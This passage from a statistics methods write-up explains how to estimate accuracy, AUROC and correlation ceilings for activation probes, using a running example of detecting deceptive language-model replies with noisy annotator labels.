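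The same algebra applies to errors in a probe's training labels. Heidari and colleagues used the difference in average activations as their probe's weights, and random label errors multiply that difference by 1 − a − b without changing its direction. Logistic regression doesn't have this guarantee. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that noisy and clean labels lead to the same best predictor if the training loss has a certain symmetry, which the logistic loss lacks. In their experiments with wrong labels, symmetric losses clearly did better than many common alternatives.

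### Ceilings from soft labels

Some replies have no definite class. If a model leaves out an inconvenient fact, 70% of competent annotators might judge its reply deceptive, and nothing in the transcript would settle the disagreement.

If ηᵢ is the soft label of transcript i (here 0.7), the best possible accuracy on that transcript is ηᵢ or 1 − ηᵢ, whichever is larger. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed simply averaging this over the test set:

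accuracy ceiling = average of max(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ).

If the annotators read exactly what the model read, this figure combines the information ceiling and the noise ceiling, because it reflects both the uncertainty the text leaves unresolved and the variation among annotators. Estimating it requires only the soft labels, without activations, a trained predictor or the transcripts. With n exact soft labels, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ) / (8n)) of the true ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 transcripts and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.021.

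In simulations where Ishida and colleagues knew the true ceiling, a small number of soft labels gave a fairly accurate estimate of it, while neural networks took far more examples to bring their error close to the best possible. The team also collected several human labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and grouped the ten types of item into two classes. The estimated ceiling was 96.5%, and an ordinary image classifier scored 96.1% when graded against labels drawn at random from the human ones, so it had little room to improve.

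Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended the method to balanced accuracy and AUROC. Write θ for the average soft label, which is the expected share of positives. Rearranged, their formulas are

balanced accuracy ceiling = 0.5 + average of |η − θ| / (4θ(1 − θ))

AUROC ceiling = 0.5 + average of |η − η′| / (4θ(1 − θ)),

where η and η′ are the soft labels of two randomly chosen transcripts. The best ranking orders transcripts by their soft labels, so the AUROC ceiling depends on how much these differ. The best balanced accuracy comes from answering "deceptive" whenever the soft label is above θ. If 14% of labels are positive, that includes a transcript with a soft label of only 0.3.

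The formulas agree with the rule for random errors. In the example with rare positives, 5% of transcripts have a soft label of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, so θ is 0.14. Two random transcripts differ by 0.8 with probability 0.095, so the average difference is 0.076. Dividing this by 4 × 0.14 × 0.86 and adding 0.5 gives 0.66 again.

Estimating an AUROC ceiling takes more data than estimating an accuracy ceiling. With exact soft labels and a known θ, the guaranteed margin of error is √(ln(2/δ) / (θ(1 − θ)n)). For 1,000 transcripts and 95% confidence, this is 0.12 when the classes are balanced and 0.28 when 5% of labels are positive. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case margins, but researchers studying rare behaviour should report a confidence interval for the ceiling as well as for the probe.

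### The bias from few annotators

Nobody observes a soft label directly. Researchers usually replace it with the share of annotators who voted "yes", which makes the ceiling too high.

Suppose every transcript has a true soft label of 0.7 and three annotators vote on each. All three agree on 37% of the transcripts by chance, and the formula treats these as certain. On the other 63%, the votes split two to one. The estimated accuracy ceiling is therefore 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × ⅔ = 0.79, although the true ceiling is 0.70.

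For AUROC the error is much larger. All the transcripts have the same soft label, so there is nothing to rank and the true ceiling is 0.50. But the vote shares differ by chance, and the formula treats those differences as real.

| Annotators per transcript | Estimated accuracy ceiling | Estimated AUROC ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
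| 50 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| True ceiling | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.50 against a ceiling of 0.83 would look like strong evidence that the model lacks the concept, even though these labels could not have revealed the concept in any model. Labelling more transcripts doesn't reduce the bias, because it depends on the number of votes per transcript.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how fast the bias in the accuracy ceiling shrinks. With m votes per transcript, the estimate is never too low on average, and a transcript with soft label η raises it by at most

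η(1 − η) / (m|2η − 1|) or √(π / (2m)), whichever is smaller.

For clear transcripts, the first limit applies and the bias falls in proportion to 1/m. For transcripts near 0.5, the bias may fall only in proportion to 1/√m. With η = 0.7 and three votes, the limit is 0.175 and the actual bias is 0.09. The bias is much smaller in datasets with mostly clear cases. For 10,000 photographs sorted into animals and objects, with about 50 votes each, it is at most 0.003, whereas the earlier limit from Ishida and colleagues was 0.557.

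Ishida and colleagues also found a way to remove the bias if a researcher knows which answer is truly more likely for each transcript. The researcher can then estimate the ceiling as the average share of votes for that answer. In the example, the more likely answer is always "deceptive", and its average share of the votes is 0.70, which is the correct ceiling.

Researchers rarely know the more likely answer, but they can put limits on the ceiling by using some annotators to predict another. With three annotators, they predict the third's label from the majority vote of the other two, breaking ties at random. If the annotators vote independently, the accuracy of this prediction is a lower bound on the ceiling, because no predictor can beat the ceiling on average. In the example, the lower bound is 0.58, and the biased estimate gives an upper bound of 0.79. With ten annotators, the range narrows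 to 0.66–0.71. For AUROC, the prediction is the other annotators' vote share, and the lower bound with three annotators is 0.50, which happens to equal the true ceiling.

These ceilings apply to a probe graded against one annotator's label. If the researcher instead grades it against the majority label of three annotators, the accuracy ceiling in the example becomes 0.784, the probability that the majority label is "deceptive". The AUROC ceiling is still 0.50.

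### A ceiling for emotion classifiers

In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (2023), Snoek, Jack and colleagues adapted the noise ceiling from neuroscience to classifiers that predict human judgements. Psychologists have proposed several competing lists of the facial movements that express each emotion. The team turned seven of these lists into classifiers and compared their predictions with people's choices. Western and East Asian participants each watched 2,400 animated faces with random combinations of movements and picked one of six emotions or "do not know" for each.

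Participants often disagreed about how to label the same face. A classifier given only the face makes the same prediction for every participant, so it can't match all their labels. Snoek and colleagues used this disagreement to estimate the highest AUROC such a classifier could reach. This ceiling averaged 0.88 across emotions. The seven classifiers averaged 0.68. Chance is 0.5, so they achieved 0.18 of the possible 0.38 improvement over chance, or 47%. They did best on surprise (0.76) and worst on fear (0.57).

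The part of the shortfall between 0.68 and the ceiling of 0.88 reflects information in the faces that the classifiers failed to use. A later step in the study supports this reading. The team added facial movements that had proved useful, dropped those that had hurt performance, and tested the revised classifiers on new faces and new participants. The median gain in AUROC ranged from 0.05 for surprise to 0.12 for anger, but the classifiers remained below the ceiling.

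The 0.12 gap between the ceiling and a perfect score comes from differences between people, some of which are systematic. The original classifiers predicted Western participants' judgments better than East Asian participants' for disgust, fear and surprise, and the difference disappeared once each culture had its own version. A classifier given information about who is judging could therefore exceed a ceiling calculated for one without it.

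Like the vote-share method, this approach depends on repeated labels. Snoek's software package for estimating such ceilings, *noiseceiling*, returns a ceiling of 1 when no example occurs more than once in the data. A researcher with only one label per transcript will therefore get a ceiling of 1, however noisy the labels are.

### Distorted soft labels

Soft labels can also be wrong because they come from a different source than the test labels. Ishida and colleagues found this problem in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A strong image classifier had a lower error rate than the minimum their method estimated, for each of four ways of dividing the photographs into two classes. The classifier also beat the estimated limit on a fresh set of photographs, which was evidence against their initial suspicion that it had overfitted the test set.

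The more likely explanation is that the two sets of labels came from different tasks. The original labels came from image searches that used the full-size photographs. The people whose votes formed the soft labels saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognise, so they disagreed more and the ceiling came out too low. When Ishida and colleagues graded the classifier against labels drawn from those same votes, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum. A deception dataset would have the same problem if its test labels came from people who had read the model's private reasoning and its soft labels came from people who had read only the model's replies.

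In 2025, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama proposed a way to correct distorted soft labels using one ordinary label per example, drawn from the same source as the test labels. The method assumes that the distorted soft labels still rank the examples correctly. Suppose a language-model judge gives five transcripts deception scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their ordinary labels are no, yes, no, yes and yes. Isotonic regression finds the values that best fit these labels without decreasing as the judge's score rises. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the procedure averages them. The corrected soft labels are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which give an accuracy ceiling of 0.80.

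The repaired ceiling equals the accuracy of the judge's own scores on the ordinary labels with the best possible cutoff. In the example, a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.7 gets four of the five transcripts right. So if the judge ranks transcripts poorly, the ceiling will be too low, even in a large sample. In a small sample, the ceiling tends to be too high because the procedure picks the best cutoff using the same labels it is scored on.

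A well-calibrated judge can still order transcripts poorly. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the transcripts it scores at 0.7 are deceptive. As Ushio and colleagues point out, a judge that scores every transcript at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set. Its scores would yield an accuracy ceiling of 0.50 even if the correct label were clear from every transcript.

If the soft labels rank the examples in the right order, the error of the repaired ceiling shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to a constant, where n is the number of examples. Cutting that bound to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many examples. For AUROC, Ushio and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound multiplied by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the fraction of positive labels. This factor is 4 for balanced classes and about 21 when 5% of labels are positive. Random noise in the soft labels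 adds error that more examples don't remove.

The repair worked well in a test on 10,000 simulated examples, 20% of them positive, with soft labels that were made either too cautious or too confident. The repaired ceilings for balanced error and AUROC were close to the true values, while the ceilings from the distorted labels were off by about ten times the width of the confidence interval. In the 2025 experiments on real images, repair also removed most of the excess error that the raw soft labels implied for CIFAR-10.

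Ishida and colleagues applied the method to peer review, estimating how predictable acceptance is at the machine learning conference ICLR. They converted reviewers' average scores to probabilities by fitting a curve to the final decisions. For 2017 to 2023, the estimated minimum error was between 6.8% and 9.6%. These estimates apply to predictions made from the average score alone. If the programme committee also considered something the score leaves out, such as the authors' replies, someone with access to that information could predict decisions more accurately.

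### Checking a ceiling by adding noise

On real data nobody knows the true ceiling, so a researcher can't check an estimate directly. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, found an indirect check. If a researcher replaces a random share ν of the labels with coin flips, the true ceiling has to fall by a known proportion:

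new accuracy ceiling = 0.5 + (1 − ν)(old accuracy ceiling − 0.5).

Replacing 20% of labels with coin flips changes about 10% of all labels, because half of the flips match the old label. A ceiling of 0.90 should then fall to 0.82. An estimate that stays at 0.90, or falls to 0.70, is unreliable.

The check shows the bias that comes from having few annotators. In the earlier example, where three annotators vote on transcripts with a soft label of 0.7, the researcher can replace individual votes with coin flips and estimate the ceiling again.

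| Share of votes replaced | True ceiling | Estimate from vote shares | What the formula predicts from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The researcher sees only the last two columns, but they are enough. The estimated accuracy hardly changes as the votes become less informative, and it is still 0.75 when every vote is a coin flip.

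The same formula holds for AUROC if the replacement labels are positive with probability θ, the same rate as the original labels. If positives are rare, coin flips add many false positives. With 5% positives, replacing 20% of labels with coin flips shrinks the gap between the AUROC ceiling and 0.5 to 32% of its former size. The simple formula gives 80%, so a researcher who applied it would reject a correct estimate. The 2026 paper by Ushio and colleagues gives the general formula for any mix of replacement labels.

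Renggli and colleagues used this check to score estimation methods. The true ceiling on the original labels must lie between the accuracy of the best available classifier and 1. If that accuracy is 0.85, the true ceiling must lie between 0.675 and 0.75 after half of the labels are replaced, and between 0.535 and 0.55 after 90% are replaced. The score adds up how far a method's estimates fall outside these limits at many noise levels. The limits tighten as the noise increases, so even a modest bias will eventually push the estimates outside them if it persists. At low noise levels, the check detects few errors unless the classifier is strong. For a deception dataset, a language model fine-tuned on the full transcripts would be a better reference classifier than the probe under study.

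Ushio and colleagues used this score in 2025 to compare ten ways of repairing soft labels on six real datasets. Isotonic regression was among the best on most of the datasets. Its penalty on Fashion-MNIST was 0.002, compared with 0.088 for a popular method that assumes a particular shape of distortion. A simpler method that fits an S-shaped curve did about as well. Results for methods that group similar scores into bins depended heavily on the number of bins.

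An estimate can pass the check and still be wrong, because real mistakes often depend on the content of the transcripts, unlike coin flips. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) extends the formula beyond uniform noise because human annotators more often confuse classes that are hard to tell apart. For two classes, a researcher can partly imitate this by flipping honest labels more often than deceptive ones, or the reverse. Ushio and colleagues found in 2026 that averaging the score over nine such mixes matched the estimators' actual variability much better than coin flips alone.

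## Applying Spearman's correction and knowing when to decline

A noise ceiling shows how much of the reachable score a probe has achieved. For graded labels, researchers can also estimate how strongly the probe's output would correlate with the labels if the labels contained no noise. Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904, and psychologists call it the correction for attenuation. With reliable labels and a few hundred examples, it is a harmless division. With unreliable labels it can produce correlations in the thousands, and researchers often do better to leave the score uncorrected. (For AUROC, the counterpart is to divide the margin above 0.5 by 1 − a − b.)

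### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose that the probe's output P and the label L each consist of a stable part and a random error. Call the stable parts P* and T, and the reliabilities ρ_P and ρ_L. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance:

Cov(P, L) = Cov(P*, T).

But they do increase the spread of both measurements. Reliability is the stable share of the variance, so the standard deviation of L is that of T divided by √ρ_L, and the same goes for P. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

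r_obs = r* × √(ρ_P × ρ_L),

where r_obs is the observed correlation and r* is the correlation between P* and T. Spearman's formula solves this for r*:

r* = r_obs / √(ρ_P × ρ_L).

If the probe always gives the same output for the same transcript, ρ_P is 1. An observed correlation of 0.56 with labels of reliability 0.64 then becomes 0.56 / √0.64 = 0.70, which is the same as dividing by the noise ceiling of 0.80.

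The derivation requires that the probe's errors and the label's errors average to zero for every example and are independent of each other. The reliability must apply to the same examples, and the same number of ratings per example, as the correlation. Li and Ni add that no repetition may shift every example at once. For example, an annotator who is consistently stricter than the others lowers the simplest intraclass correlation, which makes the correction too large.

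Any underestimate of the reliability has this effect. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) cites simulations in which coefficient alpha, the usual reliability estimate in psychology, was up to 20% too low. Because the correction divides by the square root of the reliability, an estimate that is 20% too low makes the corrected correlation about 12% too high. The formula is also exact only for ordinary correlations. It is an approximation for rank correlations, which compare the order of the examples instead of their values.

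### One reliability or two

A trained probe always gives the same output for the same activations. Its output on a prompt can still vary if researchers retrain it on a different sample, or if it reads the model's reply and that reply is generated by random sampling. Whether to correct for this variation depends on the claim.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, compared scores meant to show which steps contributed to an AI agent's success with the measured effect of replacing each step. Zhang corrected for noise in the measured effects but not in the scores, because anyone who trains an agent on the scores also gets their noise. Likewise, if a developer deploys a particular probe as a monitor, the probe's noise is part of its performance, so only the label's reliability belongs in the formula.

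For a claim about what such probes find on average, a researcher can correct for the unreliability of the probes as well as the labels. Suppose that the outputs of two probes trained on different samples correlate at 0.81. The corrected correlation is then 0.56 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.78. A researcher can check this figure by training ten probes and averaging their outputs. The average should correlate with the labels at about 0.62, or 0.77 after correcting for the labels alone. Where training takes little compute, averaging is better than correcting because it produces a probe that actually has the higher score. Neither method removes faults that all the probes share, such as those caused by small training sets.

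Correcting for both reliabilities never gives a lower correlation than correcting for one, so researchers should choose before they see the results.

### Impossible correlations

Because the formula divides one estimate by another, a corrected correlation can exceed 1, the maximum for a true correlation. Moss gives an example from Marx and Winne's 1978 study of 488 sixth-graders. Two questionnaires about the children's self-image correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation is 1.03. Sampling error explains this result as well as the hypothesis that the questionnaires measure the same thing does.

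A reliability near zero does far more damage. Li and Ni trained an image classifier several times, with different random seeds, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured the difficulty of each training photograph in two ways. EL2N is the size of the classifier's error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty is how much the predicted probability of the correct class fluctuates during training. Within each class of about 500 photographs, they correlated the two measures, each averaged over two seeds, and applied Spearman's formula.

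The corrected correlation was outside ±1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and the lowest was −0.06. The calculation raised any product of reliabilities below 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁹, which is how a corrected correlation could reach the thousands.

Near-zero reliabilities are probably not the whole explanation for the 70 classes, because both reliabilities passed a lenient significance test in 97 of the 100. The two measures also came from the same training runs, so they shared some of their noise. If the errors in two measurements correlate at c, the formula on average returns roughly

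r* + c × √((1 − ρ_P)(1 − ρ_L) / (ρ_P × ρ_L)).

Across all of CIFAR-100, errors from the same seed correlated at 0.28. If both reliabilities were 0.5, this would add 0.28 to the corrected correlation. Li and Ni's better estimate for the whole dataset, described below, is about 0.9, so adding 0.28 would push the values for many classes above 1. They present the per-class values only to illustrate the failure.

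A probe's score and its label can also share noise. Suppose the claim is that activations on a prompt predict how deceptively a model tends to reply, but the probe and the annotator both score the same sampled reply. An unusually evasive reply then raises both scores. Taking the probe's score from one reply and the label from another reply to the same prompt removes this shared noise.

Dividing by a reliability can't remove the bias that arises when the same error affects both measurements. Li and Ni simulated noisy recordings of moving objects and measured how well each step predicted the next. An error in one recorded position distorts the steps before and after it in opposite directions, and estimates from a single recording were wrong by 0.44 on average. When they paired steps from two independent recordings and then corrected for reliability, the average error was 0.0007.

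### Why separate data doesn't fix the division

Calculating the correlation and the reliabilities from different seeds or annotators prevents shared errors, but Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected value is still infinite.

The reason is the division. The squared corrected value is proportional to 1/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is an estimated reliability. The probability that ρ̂ lands in a narrow interval just above zero is roughly proportional to the interval's width, so the average of 1/ρ̂ includes a multiple of

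∫ (1/t) dt from 0 to δ,

which is infinite for any positive δ. Estimates very close to zero are rare, but the corrected values they produce are so large that the average squared error has no finite value. The proof doesn't need normally distributed noise, and it counts only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive. The same integral arises with a single estimated reliability, so a probe score corrected only for label noise has the same problem.

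A correction can still be good even though the average error is infinite. For any given true reliability, the chance of estimating it as near zero falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. The risk of a bad correction is therefore greatest when labels are noisy and examples are few, as is often the case for rare or ambiguous behaviour.

### A correction that can decline

Li and Ni propose a procedure that applies the correction only when the data show that both measurements contain signal. It uses the two mean squares from the intraclass correlation, MSB for differences between examples and MSW for disagreement within them. At the 10% significance level Li and Ni usually use, the steps are as follows.

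1. Calculate the observed correlation, if possible from different repetitions than the reliabilities.
2. For each measurement, divide MSB by MSW and compare the ratio with a threshold that pure noise would exceed only 10% of the time.
3. If either measurement fails this test, report the uncorrected correlation and mark it "declined".
4. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, u = 1 − (1 − ρ̂)/q, where q comes from the F distribution. The true reliability is no higher than u with 90% probability.
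5. Check whether the amount of noise depends on the score, using the rank correlation between each example's average and its variance. If this is beyond ±0.5, calculate another upper bound by resampling the examples, and use the larger of the two.
6. If the observed correlation uses a different number of repetitions than the reliabilities, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
7. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the bounds, and set anything beyond ±1 to ±1.

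Suppose three annotators rate 50 transcripts and a probe correlates at 0.40 with their average rating. The probe is deterministic, so only the labels need testing. For this design, the threshold for MSB/MSW is 1.36 and q is 1.39. If the average rating has an estimated reliability of 0.50, MSB/MSW is 2 and the labels pass. The upper bound on reliability is 1 − 0.50/1.39 = 0.64, and the corrected correlation is 0.40/√0.64 = 0.50, compared with 0.57 from Spearman's formula. If the estimated reliability is only 0.20, MSB/MSW is 1.25 and the labels fail. The researcher then reports the uncorrected 0.40, whereas Spearman's formula would have given 0.89.

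The test also limits how much a correction can raise the correlation. The table gives these limits for three ratings per example.

| Examples | Lowest estimated reliability that passes | Largest factor, correcting for both | Largest factor, correcting for labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 5.55 | 2.36 |

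With plenty of data, the cautious procedure lowers the corrected correlation only slightly. For 500 transcripts, an observed correlation of 0.56 and an estimated reliability of 0.64 for the average rating, it gives 0.68 instead of the 0.70 from Spearman's formula.

If the noise is normally distributed, the corrected correlation has at least an 80% chance (90% when only the labels need correcting) of being no larger in magnitude than a correction with the true reliabilities would give. This guarantee is weak, because the uncorrected correlation is never larger either. It also guards only against overestimates. An estimate that errs towards zero is cautious when a researcher claims that a model represents a concept, but it makes it easier to claim that the model does not.

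### Errors in simulation

Li and Ni measured accuracy on simulated data with a known true correlation. The base case had 50 examples with three repetitions of each measurement, the averages had a reliability of 0.2, and the true correlation was 0.4. Each other row of the table changes one setting. The entries are mean squared errors over 2,000 runs, so lower is better.

| Setting | Uncorrected | Spearman's formula, clipped to ±1 | Procedure that can decline | Runs declined |
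|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| Reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 42% |
| True correlation of 0 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 87% |
| True correlation of 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 20 examples | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 100 examples | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 examples | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With 500 examples, the procedure cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048. In the base case, it declined to apply the correction in 87% of runs and did no better than leaving the correlation uncorrected. It was not more than 0.01 worse than the uncorrected correlation in any setting.

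Matching the uncorrected correlation is a low standard here. When both reliabilities are 0.2, Spearman's relation predicts an average observed correlation of only 0.08 for a true correlation of 0.4, and 0.16 for a true correlation of 0.8. A "declined" result of 0.16 is therefore compatible with a very strong relationship. It means that the data can't support a correction, and it isn't evidence that the model lacks the concept.

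Li and Ni also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. With 20 examples and reliabilities of 0.1, dropping the significance test raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471. With 500 examples and reliabilities of 0.2, dropping the test did not raise the error, but dividing by the estimated reliabilities instead of their upper bounds raised it from 0.046 to 0.063. Significance levels between 5% and 25% gave similar results.

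They then returned to CIFAR-100 with all 50,000 training photographs, taking EL2N from one seed, dynamic uncertainty from another, and the reliabilities from two more. The observed correlation of 0.64 became 0.88. Spearman's formula gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how the seeds were assigned. Nobody knows the true correlation in real data, so this agreement shows that the estimates are stable but can't confirm that they are accurate.

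### Clipping, floors and cut-offs

The simplest response to an impossible correlation is to clip it to +1 or −1. In the base case, clipping gives an error of 0.52, more than four times that of the uncorrected correlation, because so many values end up at these extremes. Clipping beats the uncorrected correlation when the true correlation is 0.8, because the extremes are then closer to the truth. But it hides the problem from readers, who can't tell whether a reported 1.00 was originally 1.03 or 24,000. Li and Ni's procedure also clips its output, so getting possible values in all 100 CIFAR-100 classes is not evidence that those values were right.

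Another response is to set a minimum for the divisor. LeBel, Jain and Huth (2021) did this in *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*. They scanned five people listening to stories and predicted their brain activity from features of the language. They then divided each correlation by its noise ceiling, using 0.3 whenever the ceiling was lower. They chose 0.3 because it gave the most normally distributed correlations, and they report that corrected values rose above 1 without a minimum.

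A ceiling of 0.3 corresponds to a reliability of 0.09, so this floor stops the correction from multiplying any correlation by more than 3.3. But a bell-shaped set of results doesn't show that the individual results are accurate. Li and Ni tested a similar floor, a minimum of 0.1 for each of two reliabilities, in a separate set of base-case runs. With that floor, the corrected correlation had an error of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for both the uncorrected correlation and their own procedure. Even the best of eight floors, chosen using the true correlation, gave an error of 0.14 in the base case.

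Floors work better when the true correlation is high. At 0.8, a floor chosen by simulating data from the estimated reliabilities had an error of 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the procedure that can decline. To use this advantage, a researcher needs some independent reason to expect a high correlation.

Researchers can also drop measurements with low reliability. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correlations between psychological scales in people with those in language models. It corrects only the human correlations, on the grounds that the models have no equivalent of a test-taker's measurement error, and clips values beyond ±1. When the analysis used 16 short subscales instead of the full scales, the corrected results depended on the minimum reliability required to include a subscale. Reporting results for several cut-offs, as the paper does, lets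 readers see how much the choice matters.

### Intervals for corrected correlations

The most common way to calculate an interval for the corrected correlation, from Hunter and Schmidt, is to divide both ends of the observed correlation's interval by the number used to correct the correlation. With 300 transcripts, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.64. Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.60 to 0.80. This treats the label reliability of 0.64 as exact. If plausible reliabilities range from 0.50 to 0.75, the corrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.90.

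Moss simulated how often such intervals contain the true correlation, with samples of 50 to 400. The Hunter–Schmidt intervals should have contained it 95% of the time but did so 82% of the time on average. They did well with samples of 400 and very badly with samples below 200.

Moss's alternative allows for uncertainty in the observed correlation and both reliabilities. For each possible true correlation, it finds the combination of these three values that implies that correlation and is closest to the data, then converts the distance from the data into a p-value. Plotting one minus the p-value for every possible true correlation gives a confidence curve, from which readers can take an interval at any confidence level. For the two questionnaires with a corrected correlation of 1.03, the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1, compared with 0.92 to 1 for Hunter–Schmidt.

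The method is deliberately conservative. In the version for coefficient alpha, its intervals contained the true value about 97% of the time on average, although that version did poorly in some small-sample settings. The intervals can be very wide. With 100 examples, an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, Spearman's formula gives 0.40, but Moss's interval runs from −0.16 to 0.996, so the data can't rule out zero correlation or an almost perfect one.

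Fieller's method for ratios leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies each candidate true correlation by the estimated attenuation and keeps the candidate if the result is close enough to the observed correlation. Because the method doesn't divide by the attenuation, a reliability near zero produces a wide interval rather than an extreme estimate. In Li and Ni's simulations, a Fieller-type interval with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true correlation at least 95% of the time. But at a reliability of 0.2, its average width was about 1.9, nearly the full range from −1 to 1. An evaluator who wants to claim absence should report such an interval even when the point estimate is "declined", because it shows which strong correlations the data don't rule out.

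### A corrected bound that failed its own test

Zhang's study of agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, shows how even a carefully planned correction can fail. To measure the effect of a step, Zhang restarted the task from that point three times with the original action and three times with each of four alternatives. For each run of the agent, Zhang calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, then divided it by the square root of the run's estimated reliability. Zhang then took the median over all runs.

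Zhang planned to say only that no relationship was detectable at this reliability if the upper limit of the corrected median was above 0.30 for either of two scoring methods. For scores from a language-model judge, the uncorrected median was 0.11, the corrected median was 0.33 and the upper limit was 0.53.

Before relying on this limit, Zhang preregistered a simulation and a rule to withdraw the limit if it fell below a true correlation of 0.30 in more than 5% of simulated datasets. The limit fell below 0.30 in 18.7% of 2,000 datasets, so Zhang withdrew it. This result depends partly on what counts as the true correlation. The simulated effects took only a few distinct values, so a setting of 0.30 produced an average rank correlation of only 0.245. The limit was below the correlation present in each dataset in exactly 5.0% of cases, but Zhang kept to the preregistered comparison with 0.30.

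Zhang estimated a separate reliability for each run, so many estimates were very poor, and this problem would matter just as much for a probe. For one scoring method, 15 of 37 runs had an estimated reliability of zero or less, and Zhang excluded them. This alone changed the uncorrected median from 0.019 to −0.018. In another run, the reliability was zero except for a rounding error, which produced a corrected correlation of around a million. Treating that one reliability as zero lowered the upper limit from 0.17 to 0.13, below another of the planned cut-offs, 0.15. In the simulations, 4.6% to 8.4% of the corrected values for single runs were beyond ±1, and the largest was about 82 million. A researcher who tests a probe on many small datasets could avoid some of these problems by estimating one reliability from all of them, provided the labels are about equally reliable in each.

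Zhang also tried estimating reliability by resampling the repeated measurements, but rejected this method because it returned 0.48 on artificial data with a true reliability of zero. Researchers can run the same check on a reliability estimate before using it.

Withdrawing the correction didn't make the uncorrected correlation a safe upper limit. In the same simulation, the upper limit of the uncorrected median fell below 0.30 in 1,999 of 2,000 datasets. The corrected limit was unreliable, but far closer to correct. Zhang therefore reports the uncorrected correlations as a description of the data, not as limits on the true relationship.

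### Half the data or all of it

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how well one language model can convey a concept to another through labelled examples. To validate their measure, they checked whether it rose with label accuracy (AUROC). They corrected the correlation for the reliability of both quantities, because both came from limited samples and the claim was about the relationship between them. They also estimated the two quantities on separate sets of documents, which prevented shared errors from inflating the correlation.

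The reliabilities come from splitting the data in half, so they need the Spearman–Brown adjustment. For concepts from peer review, the observed correlation was 0.498 and the adjusted reliabilities were 0.795 and 0.676, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.68. Without the adjustment, the reliabilities would be about 0.66 and 0.51 and the corrected correlation about 0.86. When the data were resampled to calculate an interval for the unadjusted version, 42% of resamples gave a corrected correlation above 1.

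Spangher and colleagues disclose that they used adjusted reliabilities for some of their main results and unadjusted ones for others. For creative writing, the corrected correlation is either 0.61 or 0.78, depending on this choice. For code review, they had predicted a correlation between 0.37 and 0.51 and reported 0.62, using unadjusted reliabilities of 0.708 and 0.391. Adjusting those reliabilities gives a correlation of about 0.48, which is within the predicted range. The paper lists each of these correlations both with and without the adjustment.

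## Allowing for too few probe-training examples

A noise ceiling describes the test labels, so it doesn't change with the number of training examples. Safety datasets often have only hundreds of examples, while activations have thousands of dimensions, so researchers also need to estimate a data ceiling. This is the expected score of a probe trained on that many examples if the concept is fully readable from the activations.

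### What each extra weight costs

The effect is easiest to calculate for ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training examples. Suppose the activations have d dimensions and a Gaussian distribution, and the researcher has n training examples. Let σ² be the part of the label's variance that even the best linear probe leaves unexplained. The expected squared error on new examples is then

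test error = σ² × (1 + d/(n − d − 1)).

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short proof of this classical result, which requires n > d + 1. The fraction reflects the error added by estimating d weights from n examples.

Suppose a probe has 200 dimensions and the concept explains half of the label's variance. If the label has a variance of 1, σ² is 0.5. With 1,000 examples, the test error is 0.5 × (1 + 200/799) = 0.625, which gives an R² of 0.375. With 400 examples, the error is 0.5 × (1 + 200/199), or about 1, so R² is about zero and the concept looks absent even though it is present.

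| Training examples | Test R² if the best possible is 0.90 | If it is 0.50 | If it is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.70 | −0.51 | −1.72 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
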